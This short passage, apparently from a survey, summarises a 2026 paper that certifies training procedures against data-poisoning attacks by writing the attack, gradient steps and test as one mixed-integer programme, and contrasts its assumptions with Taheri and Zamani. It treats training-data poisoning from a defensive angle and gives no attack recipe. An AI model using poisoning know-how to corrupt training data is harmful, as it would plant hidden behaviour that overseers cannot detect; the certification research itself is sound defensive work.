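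A proof can cover every possible poisoning within the limit. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a method that needs no sample of attacks. It writes the attack, all the gradient steps and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The paper presents it as the first sound and complete method for training-time attacks, meaning that it certifies a training procedure exactly when no permitted attack succeeds. The result applies to fixed initial weights and a fixed order of the data, whereas Taheri and Zamani allow both to vary.
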